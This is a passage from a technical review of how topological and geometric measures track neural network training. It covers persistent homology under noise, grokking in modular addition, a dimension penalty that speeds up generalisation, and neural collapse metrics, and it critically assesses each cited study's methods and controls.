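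Gogulapati directly tested whether topology adds information to conventional measures, using clouds of weights instead of activations. The experiment trained 15 small networks to classify pictures of clothing, five with correct labels, five with fixed random labels and five with random labels that changed every epoch. A statistical model then predicted which type of labels each network had received from measurements in the first five epochs. It was right for 9 of the 15 networks using topology, 10 using conventional measures such as the loss and effective rank, and 9 using both. Guessing would be right for 5 on average. The experiment shows no advantage for topology, but it is too small to rule one out.

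Another topological measure largely reduces to counting. *Topological Signatures of ReLU Neural Network Activation Patterns* (Bosca, Tanweer and colleagues, 2025) studies the regions into which a network divides a two-dimensional input space. Bosca and colleagues added the corners, edges and interiors of these regions in random order and recorded Betti numbers at each step. The resulting Betti curves changed when the training loss spiked. But the highest number of components in each curve equals the number of corners, and the highest number of loops equals the number of regions. Bosca and colleagues point out that counting corners and regions directly takes much less computation.

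### Could the learning-rate schedule produce the peak?

Training software often raises the learning rate during a warmup and then lowers it. Larger weight updates generally move the representations further, so this schedule could produce a rise and fall in topological speed whatever the model was learning. Malhotra and colleagues give a learning rate of 0.0002 but don't say whether it changed during training.

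Shuffling the checkpoints can't show whether the schedule caused the peak, because a peak caused by the schedule would also depend on their order. Repeating the runs with new seeds can't show this either, since every seed would follow the same schedule. Agreement between the four models doesn't help much, because their dense runs all used the same optimisation settings.

A constant learning rate would be a better control. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* used one, with no warmup or decay, so LoRA training works without a schedule. If the peak remained under a constant rate, the schedule could not be its cause. The peak might still be an effect of LoRA, which normally starts with one of its two added matrices set to zero. The other matrix receives no gradient until the first moves away from zero, so change could accelerate at the start even at a constant rate.

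Another check is to repeat the training at several learning rates. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) did this with rates of 0.0003, 0.0001 and 0.00003. The curves for the models' behaviour coincided when plotted against the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. If the topological peak moved in the same way, its position in steps would mainly reflect the optimiser's speed, and plotting it against the cumulative learning rate would be more informative.

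### When training can merge neurons

The learning rate may affect both which topological changes are possible and how fast they happen. *Topological Invariance and Breakdown in Learning* (Yang, Poggio and colleagues, 2025) proved a result about point clouds of neurons, where each neuron's coordinates are its incoming and outgoing weights.

The proof uses the fact that swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, doesn't change what the network computes. Let x_i be the weights of neuron i and u_i its update, so that one step of training moves it to x_i + ηu_i, where η is the learning rate. Swapping neurons i and j just swaps their updates. Suppose that a change in the weights can change the updates by at most K times as much. Then the swap gives

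‖u_i − u_j‖ ≤ K‖x_i − x_j‖.

Neurons with similar weights therefore receive similar updates. If D is the distance between two neurons before a step, the distance afterwards must lie between

(1 − ηK)D and (1 + ηK)D.

If η is less than 1/K, the lower limit is above zero, so two different neurons can't merge. Yang and colleagues prove that the step then preserves the topology of the whole set. At larger learning rates, neurons can merge, which simplifies the network. The upper limit applies at any learning rate, so neurons that have become identical can't separate again.

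For gradient descent, K is the sharpness, the greatest curvature of the loss surface. Earlier research found that sharpness often rises to about 2/η during training. With a learning rate η of 0.01, the guarantee holds while sharpness is below 100, but sharpness may rise to about 200. Ordinary training could therefore begin in the range where topology can't change and later leave it.

Yang and colleagues tested this on networks with 1,024 hidden neurons that learned to recognise handwritten digits. They placed the neurons on a sphere at the start and averaged the results over 10 runs. With gradient descent, the Betti numbers stayed the same at a learning rate of 0.02 but changed at 0.5. With the Adam optimiser and a small learning rate, they stayed the same at first and changed later, once sharpness had risen enough. Every network learned the task, so the topology wasn't preserved just because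 the weights had hardly moved.

For a real network with 1,024 neurons, the theorem only guarantees that the neurons stay distinct, because a finite set of separate points has no loops or cavities of its own. The distances between neurons can still change greatly. If ηK is 0.01, the theorem allows two neurons to end up at 0.7% of their original distance after 500 steps. Betti numbers at a fixed scale could therefore change even below the threshold, though they didn't in the experiment with gradient descent.

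The result also doesn't apply to clouds of representations, where each point represents an input. Swapping two inputs with different labels changes the loss, so the symmetry argument fails. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a classifier bringing all images of one class together, however small its learning rate.

### Components but few loops in a vision transformer

In *TGO-IV*, Kapil and Upla (2026) computed persistent homology for the kind of vision transformer whose covariance spectrum they had tracked earlier. They followed a single validation image at six checkpoints between epochs 1 and 100, so each layer's point cloud contained only that image's 197 tokens.

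Components dominated the diagrams at every layer and epoch. Loops were few and short-lived, and did not increase substantially during training. Kapil and Upla report almost no cavities at any epoch, but later contradict this by basing part of their interpretation on cavities that appear midway through training and then fade.

The main change was that the components merged at smaller and smaller scales. The tokens were therefore getting closer together, possibly because the cloud had become more tightly organised or because all the activations had shrunk. Kapil and Upla used raw distances and don't report results corrected for the size of the activations.

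They also found that Wasserstein distances between neighbouring layers at the same epoch decreased as training progressed. These distances don't measure the speed of change between checkpoints. Shrinking activations would also reduce them.

The lack of loops is unsurprising because all but one of the tokens come from a 14 × 14 grid of image patches, and a filled grid has no large hole. Researchers have good reason to expect loops in other tasks, such as modular arithmetic, where *Topological Signatures of Grokking* (2026) links them to generalisation. Kapil and Upla also acknowledge that 197 points are far too few to reveal the true shape of a cloud in 384 dimensions. The method might therefore miss a ring even if the tokens formed one.

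### How noise hides a loop

Suppose many points lie on a circle of radius 1, and random noise with a standard deviation of σ moves each point along every coordinate. If two points were originally a distance D apart, their average squared distance is now

D² + 2σ²d,

where d is the number of dimensions. The noise adds the same amount for every pair, and this amount grows with each added dimension. The table gives the square roots of these averages for σ = 0.25.

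| Dimensions | Points from the same place on the circle | Points from opposite sides | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 2.06 | 4.1 |
| 50 | 2.50 | 3.20 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 11.18 | 11.36 | 1.02 |

In two dimensions, neighbours on the circle are much closer than points on opposite sides. As ε grows, edges form around the ring long before they cross it, so the loop lasts. In 1,000 dimensions, all distances are nearly the same, so edges across the ring appear at almost the same scale as edges around it, and the loop disappears almost as soon as it forms. Random variation in the distances also produces many false loops with similarly short lifetimes.

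Damrich, Berens and Kobak (2023), in *Persistent Homology for High-dimensional Data Based on Spectral Methods*, tested whether persistent homology could find the loop in 1,000 points sampled from a circle with added noise. They scored each persistence diagram by the gap in persistence between the two longest-lived loops, as a fraction of the longest loop's persistence. They set the score to zero if no loop's death was at least 1.25 times its birth. With Euclidean distances in 50 dimensions, the score fell to zero at a noise level of about 0.2. At a noise level of 0.25, the method couldn't find the loop in more than about 30 dimensions.

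The stability theorem says that small changes to a cloud make only small changes to its persistence diagram. This result is consistent with the theorem because noise of 0.25 in each of 50 coordinates moves a typical point by about 1.8, almost the diameter of the circle.

Hiraoka, Imoto and colleagues (2024) proved a more general result for a fixed number of points. As the number of noisy dimensions grows, the loops in the diagram appear at ever larger scales, but their persistence stays bounded. The diagram therefore becomes unreliable for inferring the original shape.

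Variation unrelated to a loop can hide it just as noise does, even though a network's activations contain no measurement error, since the same weights and input give the same result. The effect depends on how many directions share this variation, and the participation ratio gives a useful count. For Gaussian variation with participation ratio R, squared distances typically differ from their average by a fraction of about √(2/R), which is 63% when R is 5 but only 10% when R is 200. If a cloud's participation ratio rises during training, a loop could therefore disappear from the persistence diagram even though the network still arranges its inputs in a ring.

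Malhotra and colleagues compared their clouds with random Gaussian clouds that had the same number of points and dimensions. The random clouds contained about 238 loops, so a large number of loops in a language model's diagram is not evidence of structure. The persistence entropy of the random clouds' components was about 5.07. This is approximately the maximum, ln 159, for the samples of 160 points used, in which 159 components eventually merge. The entropy was this high because the components all merged at nearly the same scale. The language models' values after fine-tuning were also close to the maximum, so this measure does little to distinguish them from random clouds.

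### What spectral distances repair

One remedy is to reduce the number of dimensions first. Hiraoka and colleagues proved that a normalised form of principal component analysis keeps the error in the diagram bounded, but doesn't remove it. The method requires knowing how many dimensions the true structure occupies, which researchers usually don't know. It also discards directions with little variance, which in language models can contain most of the information needed for a task.

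Damrich and colleagues instead change how they measure distance. They link each point to its k nearest neighbours and ignore the lengths of the links. Even when all distances are similar, a point's nearest neighbours tend to come from the same part of the circle. They then use a random walk along these links to define two "spectral" distances.

Effective resistance is based on the average number of steps a random walker takes to get from one point to another and back. In large networks, this number depends mostly on how many links the two points have, so Damrich and colleagues use a corrected version that removes this effect. Diffusion distance compares where two walkers starting from different points are likely to be after a set number of steps.

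Both spectral distances take account of all the routes between two points. Noise can create a stray link across the circle, but a random walker rarely takes it, so it has little effect on these distances. If distance were the length of the shortest route, a single stray link would bring opposite sides close together and could destroy the loop.

For the circle in 50 dimensions, both spectral distances still detected the loop at noise levels where Euclidean distance failed. They also performed best on six single-cell gene activity datasets where biologists already knew which cycles to expect. On a torus (the surface of a doughnut) with 1,000 points, effective resistance did no better than Euclidean distance and diffusion distance did worse, but both did better than Euclidean distance when the points were denser. The weaker results with sparse points are a concern for language model studies,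 which often use only a few hundred points because the method requires so much computation.

Spectral distances would have another advantage for tracking. Doubling all the activations leaves each point's nearest neighbours the same, so growth of this kind can't make loops appear longer-lived. However, a tiny movement can change which points count as neighbours and make the distances jump between checkpoints. Damrich and colleagues suggest using their method on neural network activations, but they tested it only on artificial shapes and cell data. In the cell data, some long-lived loops didn't match the known cycles, so the researchers recommend checking which points form a loop before interpreting it.

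## Grokking as a test with a known answer

Nobody knows in advance what shape a language model's representations should have, so it is hard to check whether a change in a persistence diagram or a dimension estimate reflects anything the model has learned. For modular addition, a small task that is also the standard setting for grokking (delayed generalisation), researchers already know much about that shape. They can therefore use the task to test whether a measure responds to the right structure, and whether it changes before, during or after accuracy improves.

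### Adding numbers on a circle

Modular addition works like a clock, where five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock because the count starts again after 12. With a modulus of p, the numbers run from 0 to p − 1, and the answer is the remainder when a + b is divided by p. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input shows that 5 comes after 4. It learns a vector, called an embedding, for each symbol, and the p embeddings form a point cloud.

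A network can solve the task by placing each number a on a circle at the angle 2πfa/p, where the frequency f is a whole number. Adding b then means turning by the angle for b, and sums restart from 0 at p because the angle for p is a whole number of turns. With f = 1, the numbers go round the circle in their usual order. With p = 7 and f = 3, the order is 0, 5, 3, 1, 6, 4, 2, which works just as well. If p is prime, every frequency from 1 to p − 1 gives p evenly spaced points.

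A single circle barely separates the right answer from its neighbours. Suppose the network scores each candidate answer c by cos(2πf(a + b − c)/p). The right answer scores 1, but with p = 197 its neighbours on the circle score 0.9995. Trained networks usually combine several frequencies. A number next to the right answer on one circle is usually further from it on another, so the combined scores separate the two better. Each circle takes two dimensions, so embeddings with five equally strong frequencies would have an effective rank and a participation ratio of 10.

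Weight decay may explain why networks settle on circles. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (Tan, Gai and Zhang, 2026) compares two ways of arranging the output weights for 97 possible answers. One is a circle, and the other keeps all the answers equally far apart, which takes 96 dimensions. In the paper's example, the circle's loss is about 0.24 higher, but the sum of its singular values, which weight decay penalises when the layer is a product of two matrices, is 13.9 instead of 96.5. The circle therefore has the lower total loss, including the penalty, once the penalty's coefficient exceeds about 0.003. At the example's settings, however, both arrangements give the right answer a probability of only 2–3%, so this threshold may not apply to a well-trained network.

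The expected shape also depends on the layer. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) grouped the neurons of trained networks by frequency and studied each group separately, using all 3,481 pairs of numbers for a modulus of 59. When a network adds the two embeddings, the points fill a disc. A point's direction depends on the sum of the two numbers, and its distance from the centre depends on their difference. When a network receives the two embeddings side by side, the points form a torus. Near the output, both kinds of network produce a circle or a wider ring.

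The measurements matched these predictions well. Two principal directions accounted for more than 99% of the variance in the discs, and four directions accounted for about 25% each in the torus. The Betti numbers, computed for 100 seeds of each model, mostly matched too, but persistent homology gave some output rings the Betti numbers of discs. In every such case that Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues checked by hand, the method had missed a hole of small radius. A Betti number can therefore be wrong even when it is computed from thousands of points and the expected topology is known.

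### The delay

Researchers train the network on some of the p² pairs and test it on the rest. Alethea Power and colleagues described grokking in small transformers in 2022. The networks reached almost perfect accuracy on the training pairs while test accuracy stayed close to chance, and they learned to answer the test pairs only after much more training.

In *Topological Signatures of Grokking*, Tang and colleagues trained two-layer transformers and feed-forward networks without attention on moduli of 113, 149 and 197. They used five seeds per setting and saved a checkpoint every 500 steps for 60,000 steps. With a modulus of 197, the transformers fitted their training pairs within a few thousand steps. Those trained on 30% of all pairs generalised around steps 15,000–20,000, and those trained on 20% around steps 35,000–45,000.

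The delay also grows with the modulus, p. In experiments with nine prime moduli from 29 to 113, *Grokking* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that the time to generalise grew roughly as p^2.2, so doubling the modulus would make it about 4.6 times as long.

During the delay, training accuracy is nearly the same in runs that will soon generalise and in runs that won't. A measure of the representations would be useful if it could distinguish these runs.

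### Loops appear and dimension falls

Tang and colleagues computed persistent homology on the embeddings and local intrinsic dimension on the second layer's representations. The table gives their results for transformers with a modulus of 197.

| Measure | Before generalising | After generalising |
|---|---|---|
| Longest loop lifetime | About 0.08 | 0.20–0.25 |
| Total loop lifetime | About 20 | 30–50 |
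| Local intrinsic dimension | 20–25 | About 5 |

The changes came at about the same time as the rise in test accuracy, regardless of the share of pairs used for training. The longest loop lifetime also rose in the feed-forward networks, to 0.29–0.35 in the embeddings and 0.4–0.5 in the third hidden layer.

Two of the usual alternative explanations don't apply here. The learning rate was constant after the first ten steps, so its schedule can't have caused a change thousands of steps later. Tang and colleagues also centred and normalised each cloud before computing its loops, so the longer lifetimes don't simply reflect larger activations.

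The total lifetime is harder to interpret than the longest one. Before the network generalised, no loop lasted longer than about 0.08, yet the total was about 20, so the 197 points must have formed at least 250 loops. Most were probably the short-lived loops that random point clouds also contain. The total can also fall as a clearer loop appears. In the third hidden layer of the feed-forward networks with a modulus of 149, it fell from about 15 to 8–10 while the longest lifetime rose.

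Even the longest loop was probably far from a perfect circle. If 197 points were evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the loop would appear at a scale of 0.03 and disappear at 1.74, a lifetime of about 1.7. This comparison is rough because the paper doesn't give the scale of its normalised clouds. One likely reason for a shorter lifetime is that the embeddings combine several frequencies. Numbers that are neighbours on one circle are far apart on another, so the 197 points don't form one clean ring. Separating the frequencies first, as Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues did, would give a clearer test.

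The dimension estimate of 5 doesn't match the ideal structure either. A pair of numbers has only two free coordinates, so an ideal continuous version of the representation would have at most two dimensions. But with a few circles and a limited set of numbers, a point's nearest neighbours may differ from it on every circle at once, which raises the estimate.

### Accuracy changed first in the transformers

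Tang and colleagues compared the timing by correlating changes in test accuracy between successive checkpoints with changes in the topological measures, shifting one series relative to the other. In the transformers, the correlation was strongest when the topological change came about 1,000 steps after the change in accuracy. In the feed-forward networks, there was almost no lag. Neither result supports using loops as an early warning of generalisation.

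Tang and colleagues suggest that the transformer first finds a working solution and then reorganises its representations. Tan and colleagues offer a possible mechanism. The gradient reaching the last hidden layer is a weighted sum of the output weight vectors. If these vectors lie in a plane, the gradient moves the hidden representations only within that plane, while weight decay shrinks whatever lies outside it. The output layer would therefore organise first and the embeddings would follow. But Tan and colleagues start with output weights that already lie in a plane, and their argument doesn't explain why the feed-forward networks showed no lag.

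The circles may also have formed before they appeared in the persistence diagrams. Variation in many other directions can hide a loop, and the dimension estimates suggest there was a lot of it before the networks generalised. A network might already have been using its circles while variation left over from memorising the training pairs hid them. One could test this by projecting the embeddings from every earlier checkpoint onto the frequencies used at the end of training, then computing persistent homology on the projections. If the loop appeared there before accuracy rose, the 1,000-step lag would reflect the removal of other variation rather than the formation of the circle.

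### Dimension measured on training data

*Less is More* uses an arithmetic experiment to test whether training data alone can reveal that a network is generalising. Ruppik and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on addition modulo 197, using between 10% and 50% of the pairs and five seeds for each amount. They estimated the average local dimension of the last layer's representations of the training pairs.

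In every setting, the dimension rose during the first few thousand steps, then fell in the runs that generalised. With 10% or 15% of the pairs, the networks didn't generalise within 60,000 steps, and the dimension stayed mostly flat after its initial rise. Training accuracy was almost perfect in both groups, so the dimension contained information that training accuracy didn't.

Ruppik and colleagues describe the fall in dimension as predicting grokking, but it began at about the same time as the rise in validation accuracy. The measure therefore didn't forecast generalisation, though it usefully detected it without held-out answers. The groups also differed in how much training data they had, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of generalisation. The timing within individual runs is better evidence, because the fall in dimension coincided with the rise in accuracy in each run, even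 though the onset varied a great deal between seeds.

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2022) had earlier found the same association in *Relating Regularization and Generalization through the Intrinsic Dimension of Activations*. They trained 16 small transformers on modular division with different amounts of data and weight decay, then applied TwoNN to the last layer's representations of validation pairs. The lowest dimension each model reached averaged 8.53 among models that generalised within 40,000 steps and 16.16 among the others.

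In some runs with little training data, the dimension jumped as the model began to generalise, then fell below its earlier level. A monitor that detected only falls would have missed the start of the transition. Brown and colleagues suggest the jump might reflect an escape from a local minimum of the loss, but they didn't test this.

### What each measure misses

Each point in the embedding cloud stands for a known number, so researchers can also use Fourier analysis. They list the values of each embedding coordinate in number order (0, 1, 2 and so on), then calculate how much of the variation occurs at each frequency. If the numbers lie on a few circles, a few frequencies account for most of the variation.

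Tang and colleagues show a representative transformer run in which the Fourier spectrum of the embeddings was spread out at first and gradually became concentrated in a few frequencies. They also measured accuracy using only the dominant frequencies in the network's output, and again after removing them. The paper reports that both accuracies closely followed test accuracy. The first result makes sense, but the second is difficult to interpret because removing frequencies that the network relies on should lower its accuracy.

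Zhang and colleagues found a similar Fourier concentration in the embeddings of a 48-layer transformer. The effective rank of its weights, computed from singular values, fell during the same transition. When they shuffled the entries of the final embedding matrix, the Fourier concentration dropped to the level of a random matrix, so it depended on the arrangement of the values and not only on their sizes.

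Four artificial arrangements show how the measures differ.

| Arrangement of the numbers | Fourier power in one frequency | Long-lived loop | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle, in an order that suits addition | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Circle, in random order | No | Yes | 1 |
| Line, with positions cos(2πa/p) | Yes | No | 1 |
| Random cloud in many dimensions | No | No | High |

Persistent homology can't distinguish a circle that supports addition from one with the numbers in a useless order. Fourier power detects the order but can't distinguish a circle from a line on which a and p − a share the same point. Intrinsic dimension is the same for both circles and the line. A network has probably learned circular addition if its Fourier power is concentrated and its representation also contains a loop.

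The table gives the true dimension of the underlying curve, which an estimator may fail to recover. TwoNN would fail on a perfectly regular circle, as it did on the evenly spaced helix. Tang and colleagues avoided this by estimating dimension from hidden representations, so their loops and dimensions describe different point clouds. Their results show that changes in both accompany generalisation, but don't directly compare the two methods.

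Fourier analysis also requires the researcher to know what structure to look for. Persistent homology needs less prior knowledge, since it doesn't use the labels of the points. But without those labels, or some other test, a researcher who finds a loop can't tell what it represents.

### Shuffled labels and handwritten digits

Tang and colleagues shuffled the answers to some of the training pairs to check whether long training alone produces the loop. The transformers still generalised when up to 10% of the answers were shuffled, and the correlation between the longest loop lifetime in the embeddings and test accuracy stayed between 0.69 and 0.80. With 20% shuffled, they didn't generalise within 60,000 steps, and the correlation fell to 0.08.

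The fall in correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because no measure can closely follow test accuracy that barely changes. The loop curves are more convincing, because the rise in the longest lifetime also shrank and then disappeared as more answers were shuffled. This makes it unlikely that training time or memorisation alone produces the loop. But in this task, learning the cyclic structure is nearly the same thing as generalising, so the experiment can't show that loops accompany generalisation in other tasks.

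The feed-forward networks changed more gradually. In their deeper hidden layers, the correlation with the longest loop was still 0.50–0.56 with half of the answers shuffled, and it disappeared only when all of them were shuffled.

Tang and colleagues repeated the analysis on handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, varying the size of the starting weights. The longest loop lifetime rose slowly and irregularly, while the total lifetime peaked at around 25,000–50,000 steps and then declined. No single loop dominated, which isn't surprising because the ten kinds of digit don't form a natural cycle. Test accuracy also rose more gradually than in modular addition, so there was no sharp transition for a topological change to match. The MNIST result shows that a growing loop isn't a general sign of learning, but it doesn't show that persistent homology fails on images.

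### A penalty that speeds up generalisation

The studies so far show that compression accompanies grokking but not that it causes grokking. *How to Tame Grokking* (Kazanskii, 2026) intervened directly by adding a penalty on variance outside a layer's leading directions.

The penalty uses the covariance eigenvalues of a layer's representations, sorted so that λ₁ is the largest. For a target dimension k in a layer with d units, it is

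λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + … + λ_d.

With a target of 16, for example, the penalty applies to variance along the 17th and later directions, but not the first 16. The training loss includes this penalty, summed over the hidden layers. In the main experiments, the penalty started at step 2,000, after the network had had time to fit the training data, and rose to full strength over the next 333 steps.

The network was feed-forward, with 128 units in each hidden layer, and was trained on 30% of the pairs for addition modulo 97. Without the penalty, it took about 362,000 steps on average to generalise. This average counts one run that never generalised as 500,000 steps, the limit of the experiment. With the penalty, the average was about 7,000 steps.

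With the best settings for each task, the penalty also reduced the average number of steps from 331,000 to 8,400 for modular division and from 300,000 to 12,800 for combining permutations. Small transformers improved less, by a factor of 1.5 to 2.

Varying when the penalty started gives further evidence that it had an effect. The networks generalised at about step 8,100 on average when it started at step 4,000, and at about step 25,500 when it started at step 16,000. Both are far earlier than without the penalty. Starting at step 500 was less effective than starting at step 2,000, perhaps because the network had not yet learned enough.

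### Did lower dimension cause it?

In the experiment, the penalty made networks generalise sooner, but this may not be because their representations had fewer dimensions, since the penalty changes other things too.

The network can reduce the penalty by shrinking its representations, without changing the shape of the cloud they form. Suppose a layer has 128 units with a variance of 1 along every direction. With a target of 64, the penalty is 64. Halving every activation cuts each variance to a quarter and the penalty to 16, but the participation ratio stays at 128.

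In these networks, layer normalisation limits how freely the activations can shrink. But the network could still reduce the variance by giving all its representations a large shared component, which would bring them closer together. Kazanskii found that the penalty's strongest immediate effect was to reduce the distance between neighbouring representations, measured after scaling each one to the same length. This is consistent with either a general contraction or a loss of dimensions.

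The choice of target also had little effect on when networks generalised. The table shows averages over up to five seeds per setting.

| Target dimension | Participation ratio below half its initial value | Network generalises |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Step 19,100 | Step 283,400 |
| 64 | Step 3,700 | Step 5,900 |
| 32 | Step 3,700 | Step 6,600 |
| 16 | Step 3,900 | Step 6,900 |
| 8 | Step 3,800 | Step 6,700 |

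The fastest average came from the mildest target, 64, which is half the layer's width. If lower dimension were the main cause, stronger compression should have helped more. The final dimensions varied with the target, but the accuracy curves stayed broadly similar.

In a larger sweep with ten seeds, strong compression was slower and less reliable. Runs with targets of 2, 4 and 8 took an average of 15,000–18,000 steps, compared with 7,000 for targets of 16 and 64. The pattern wasn't smooth, since a target of 48 took 14,500. Differences of a few thousand steps between targets may be mostly chance, but the results don't support the idea that fewer dimensions are always better.

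The penalty was more clearly harmful in wider transformers. With a target of 4, it roughly halved the time to generalise in a transformer 32 units wide. At widths of 64 and 128, all five runs generalised without the penalty, but with it only two did at 64 and one at 128. Four dimensions leave room for only two circles, so the target may have removed frequencies that the wider networks needed. Kazanskii didn't test this, but one could by applying Fourier analysis to the failed runs.

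The measured speedup also depends on the baseline. Kazanskii's main baseline used a weight decay of 0.1. Raising it to 1.0, with no penalty on the representations, reduced the average time to generalise from 362,000 to 27,200 steps, though with large variation between runs. With no weight decay, none of the five runs generalised within 500,000 steps. Training with the penalty is therefore about 50 times faster than the main baseline, but only about four times faster than the best weight decay setting.

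Two more controls would help separate the possible causes. One would penalise the total variance, including variance along the leading directions, to test whether contraction alone speeds up generalisation. The other would penalise the fraction of variance outside the leading directions, so that shrinking the whole cloud would not reduce the penalty. If only the second sped up generalisation, the case that dimension matters would be much stronger.

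### How the threshold creates an early sign

Kazanskii concludes that a collapse in dimension consistently comes before grokking. But for networks without the penalty, the paper gives two different accounts of when the collapse happens. In one passage, dimension stays high for most of training and drops sharply near the transition. In another, the collapse happens at around 15,000–25,000 steps and grokking at around 250,000–500,000.

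Both descriptions could fit a curve that falls twice, depending on the threshold for "collapse". Suppose the participation ratio starts at 40, falls to 18 by step 20,000, stays there until step 280,000 and then drops to 6 as the network generalises. If "collapse" means falling below half the initial value, it happens by step 20,000 and gives more than 250,000 steps of warning. If it means falling below a quarter, it happens at about step 280,000 and gives almost none.

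Kazanskii counted collapse as soon as dimension fell to half its initial value, but used a much stricter criterion for grokking. Training accuracy had to be perfect, and test accuracy had to exceed 99.9% for ten evaluations in a row. A network might reach 50% test accuracy long before it met this standard. Combining an easy threshold for dimension with a hard one for accuracy makes collapse appear to precede grokking by longer. Reporting the lag for several thresholds on both curves would show how much it depends on these choices.

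A useful early sign must also be rarer or absent in runs that don't generalise. Without the penalty, none of Kazanskii's ten feed-forward runs with widths of 32 and 64 generalised within 500,000 steps. The paper doesn't report whether their dimension also fell below half its initial value. If it did, the early fall would be an ordinary part of fitting the training data and would not predict grokking. The experiments by Ruppik and colleagues and by Brown and colleagues are stronger on this point because they compare dimension between runs that generalised and runs that didn't.

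Tang and colleagues correlated changes over time, which avoids having to choose a threshold. But their checkpoints were 500 steps apart, so the 1,000-step lag in the transformers spans only two intervals. The near-zero lag in the feed-forward networks could likewise be off by a few hundred steps in either direction.

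## Class geometry in classifiers and the dispute over compression

Image classifiers, like networks that learn modular addition, have an ideal shape that researchers can test for. Because every probe input has a class label, they can measure how far each class spreads out and how the classes lie relative to one another. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) found that when training continues for long enough, the representations of each class in the last layer before the output shrink towards a single point, and the class means spread out evenly. They called this neural collapse.

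### Three measures of collapse

The first measure compares the spread within classes with the spread between them. Let Σ_W be the covariance of the representations around their own class means, and Σ_B the covariance of the class means around the overall mean. One common version is

NC1 = Tr(Σ_W) / Tr(Σ_B),

where Tr (the trace) adds up the variance in all directions. A value of 0.01 means that the variance within classes is 1% of the variance between them.

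NC2 measures how evenly the class means are spread. If K class means are spread evenly, the cosine of the angle between any two of them, measured from the overall mean, is −1/(K−1). Three class means then form an equilateral triangle, and four form a regular tetrahedron. With ten classes, every angle is about 96°. NC2 is how far the actual cosines are from this ideal value, on average.

NC3 concerns the output layer, which has one weight vector for each class. In the collapsed state, each vector points in the same direction as its class mean. NC3 is 1 minus the average cosine between each weight vector and its class mean.

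All three measures are zero in the ideal state. If the classes are of equal size, the covariance spectrum has K−1 equal eigenvalues, so effective rank and participation ratio are both 9 for ten classes. But a round nine-dimensional cloud with no class structure would give the same values, so the labels are needed to tell the two cases apart.

Papers use different formulas for these measures. *Optimizer Choice Matters for the Emergence of Neural Collapse* (Zhao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) defines NC1 as Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†)/K, where † denotes the pseudo-inverse. This version counts within-class variation only along directions that separate the class means. Suppose two class means lie at −1 and 1 on a horizontal axis, and each class has a variance of 0.01 horizontally and 1 vertically. The trace ratio is 1.01, which suggests no collapse, while the pseudo-inverse version gives 0.005.

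### After training error reaches zero

Training error only counts how often the network gives the highest score to a wrong class. When it reaches zero, the loss is still positive, so training continues to change the representations. Papyan and colleagues call this stage the terminal phase of training.

An experiment in *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (Rupa, 2026) shows how much a researcher could miss by stopping at zero training error. A feed-forward network with five hidden layers reached 100% training accuracy on handwritten digits by epoch 10, when NC1 was about 0.3. It was still about 0.1 at epoch 200 and fell below 0.01 only at epoch 310.

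The last part of this fall came after Rupa switched the loss from cross-entropy to squared error, which was done after 200 epochs to speed up the collapse. In a run that used cross-entropy throughout, NC1 never fell below 0.076 in 600 epochs. The epoch numbers below therefore apply to this two-stage procedure, not to ordinary training.

### The length of the representations

Rupa varied the network's width and weight decay, with three seeds per setting, and recorded the first epoch at which NC1 fell below 0.01. The table also gives the average norm of the representations at that epoch.

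| Setting | Epoch of collapse | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Width 128 | 383 | 1.24 |
| Width 1,024 | 257 | 1.08 |
| Weight decay 0.00001 | 380 | 1.04 |
| Weight decay 0.00005 | 290 | 0.98 |
| Weight decay 0.0001 | 297 | 1.08 |
| Weight decay 0.0005 | No collapse | – |

The settings changed when collapse occurred much more than the length at which it occurred. Rupa concludes that each combination of architecture and dataset has its own characteristic length, such as 5.87 for ResNet-20, a convolutional network, on the same digits.

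To test whether reaching this length causes collapse, Rupa rescaled the last hidden layer's weights just before the switch to squared error. The average length started at 4.9, 16.2 or 48.7, but in all three cases it was between 1.05 and 1.10 by the time of collapse, which didn't change significantly. Training therefore drives the length to a particular value, but reaching that value doesn't trigger the collapse.

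The characteristic length Rupa measured in the feed-forward network seems mostly to reflect the size of the targets. Squared error trains the network to give the right class a score of 1 and the others 0. In a collapsed network with ten classes and negligible weight decay, the best score for the right class is 0.9, which equals the length of the representation times the length of the class's weight vector. If the two are equally long, each has a length of √0.9, or about 0.95, which is close to Rupa's measurement. Only the product is fixed, so ResNet-20 could reach the same score with longer representations and shorter weight vectors.

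The length also depends on the cutoff used to define collapse. With a cutoff of 0.05 instead of 0.01, the average for the standard feed-forward network was 1.81. Rupa's results don't establish an effect of depth, because the shallower networks only had to reach 0.05 and the deeper ones 0.01. Rupa reports that networks with three hidden layers collapsed fastest, at epoch 250, and those with seven slowest, at epoch 340.

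Length does not give a useful early warning either. In 12 runs it crossed its characteristic value an average of 75 epochs before collapse, but that value was calculated from the networks after they had collapsed. Rupa compared length with training loss, training error, weight norm and gradient norm, and found that none gave a useful lead over NC1.

### Why the optimiser matters

Zhao and colleagues trained two kinds of image classifier on three datasets with six optimisers, varying the learning rate, momentum and weight decay across 3,888 runs. They found that collapse depended on how the optimiser applied weight decay. Adam uses coupled weight decay, which adds the decay to the gradient and then rescales the result separately for each weight. AdamW uses decoupled weight decay, which rescales only the gradient and shrinks the weights in a separate step.

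The table shows the final values for one set of runs on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes each update from a small random batch of examples and does not rescale the update separately for each weight.

| Optimiser | Weight decay | NC1 | NC2 | NC3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | Coupled | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| SGDW | Decoupled | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.80 |
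| Adam | Coupled | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| AdamW | Decoupled | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.78 |

To explain the difference between Adam and AdamW, Zhao and colleagues looked at the sum of the output layer's weight vectors. In a fully collapsed network these vectors point evenly away from one another, so they add up to zero. If the sum does not approach zero during training, the network cannot fully collapse.

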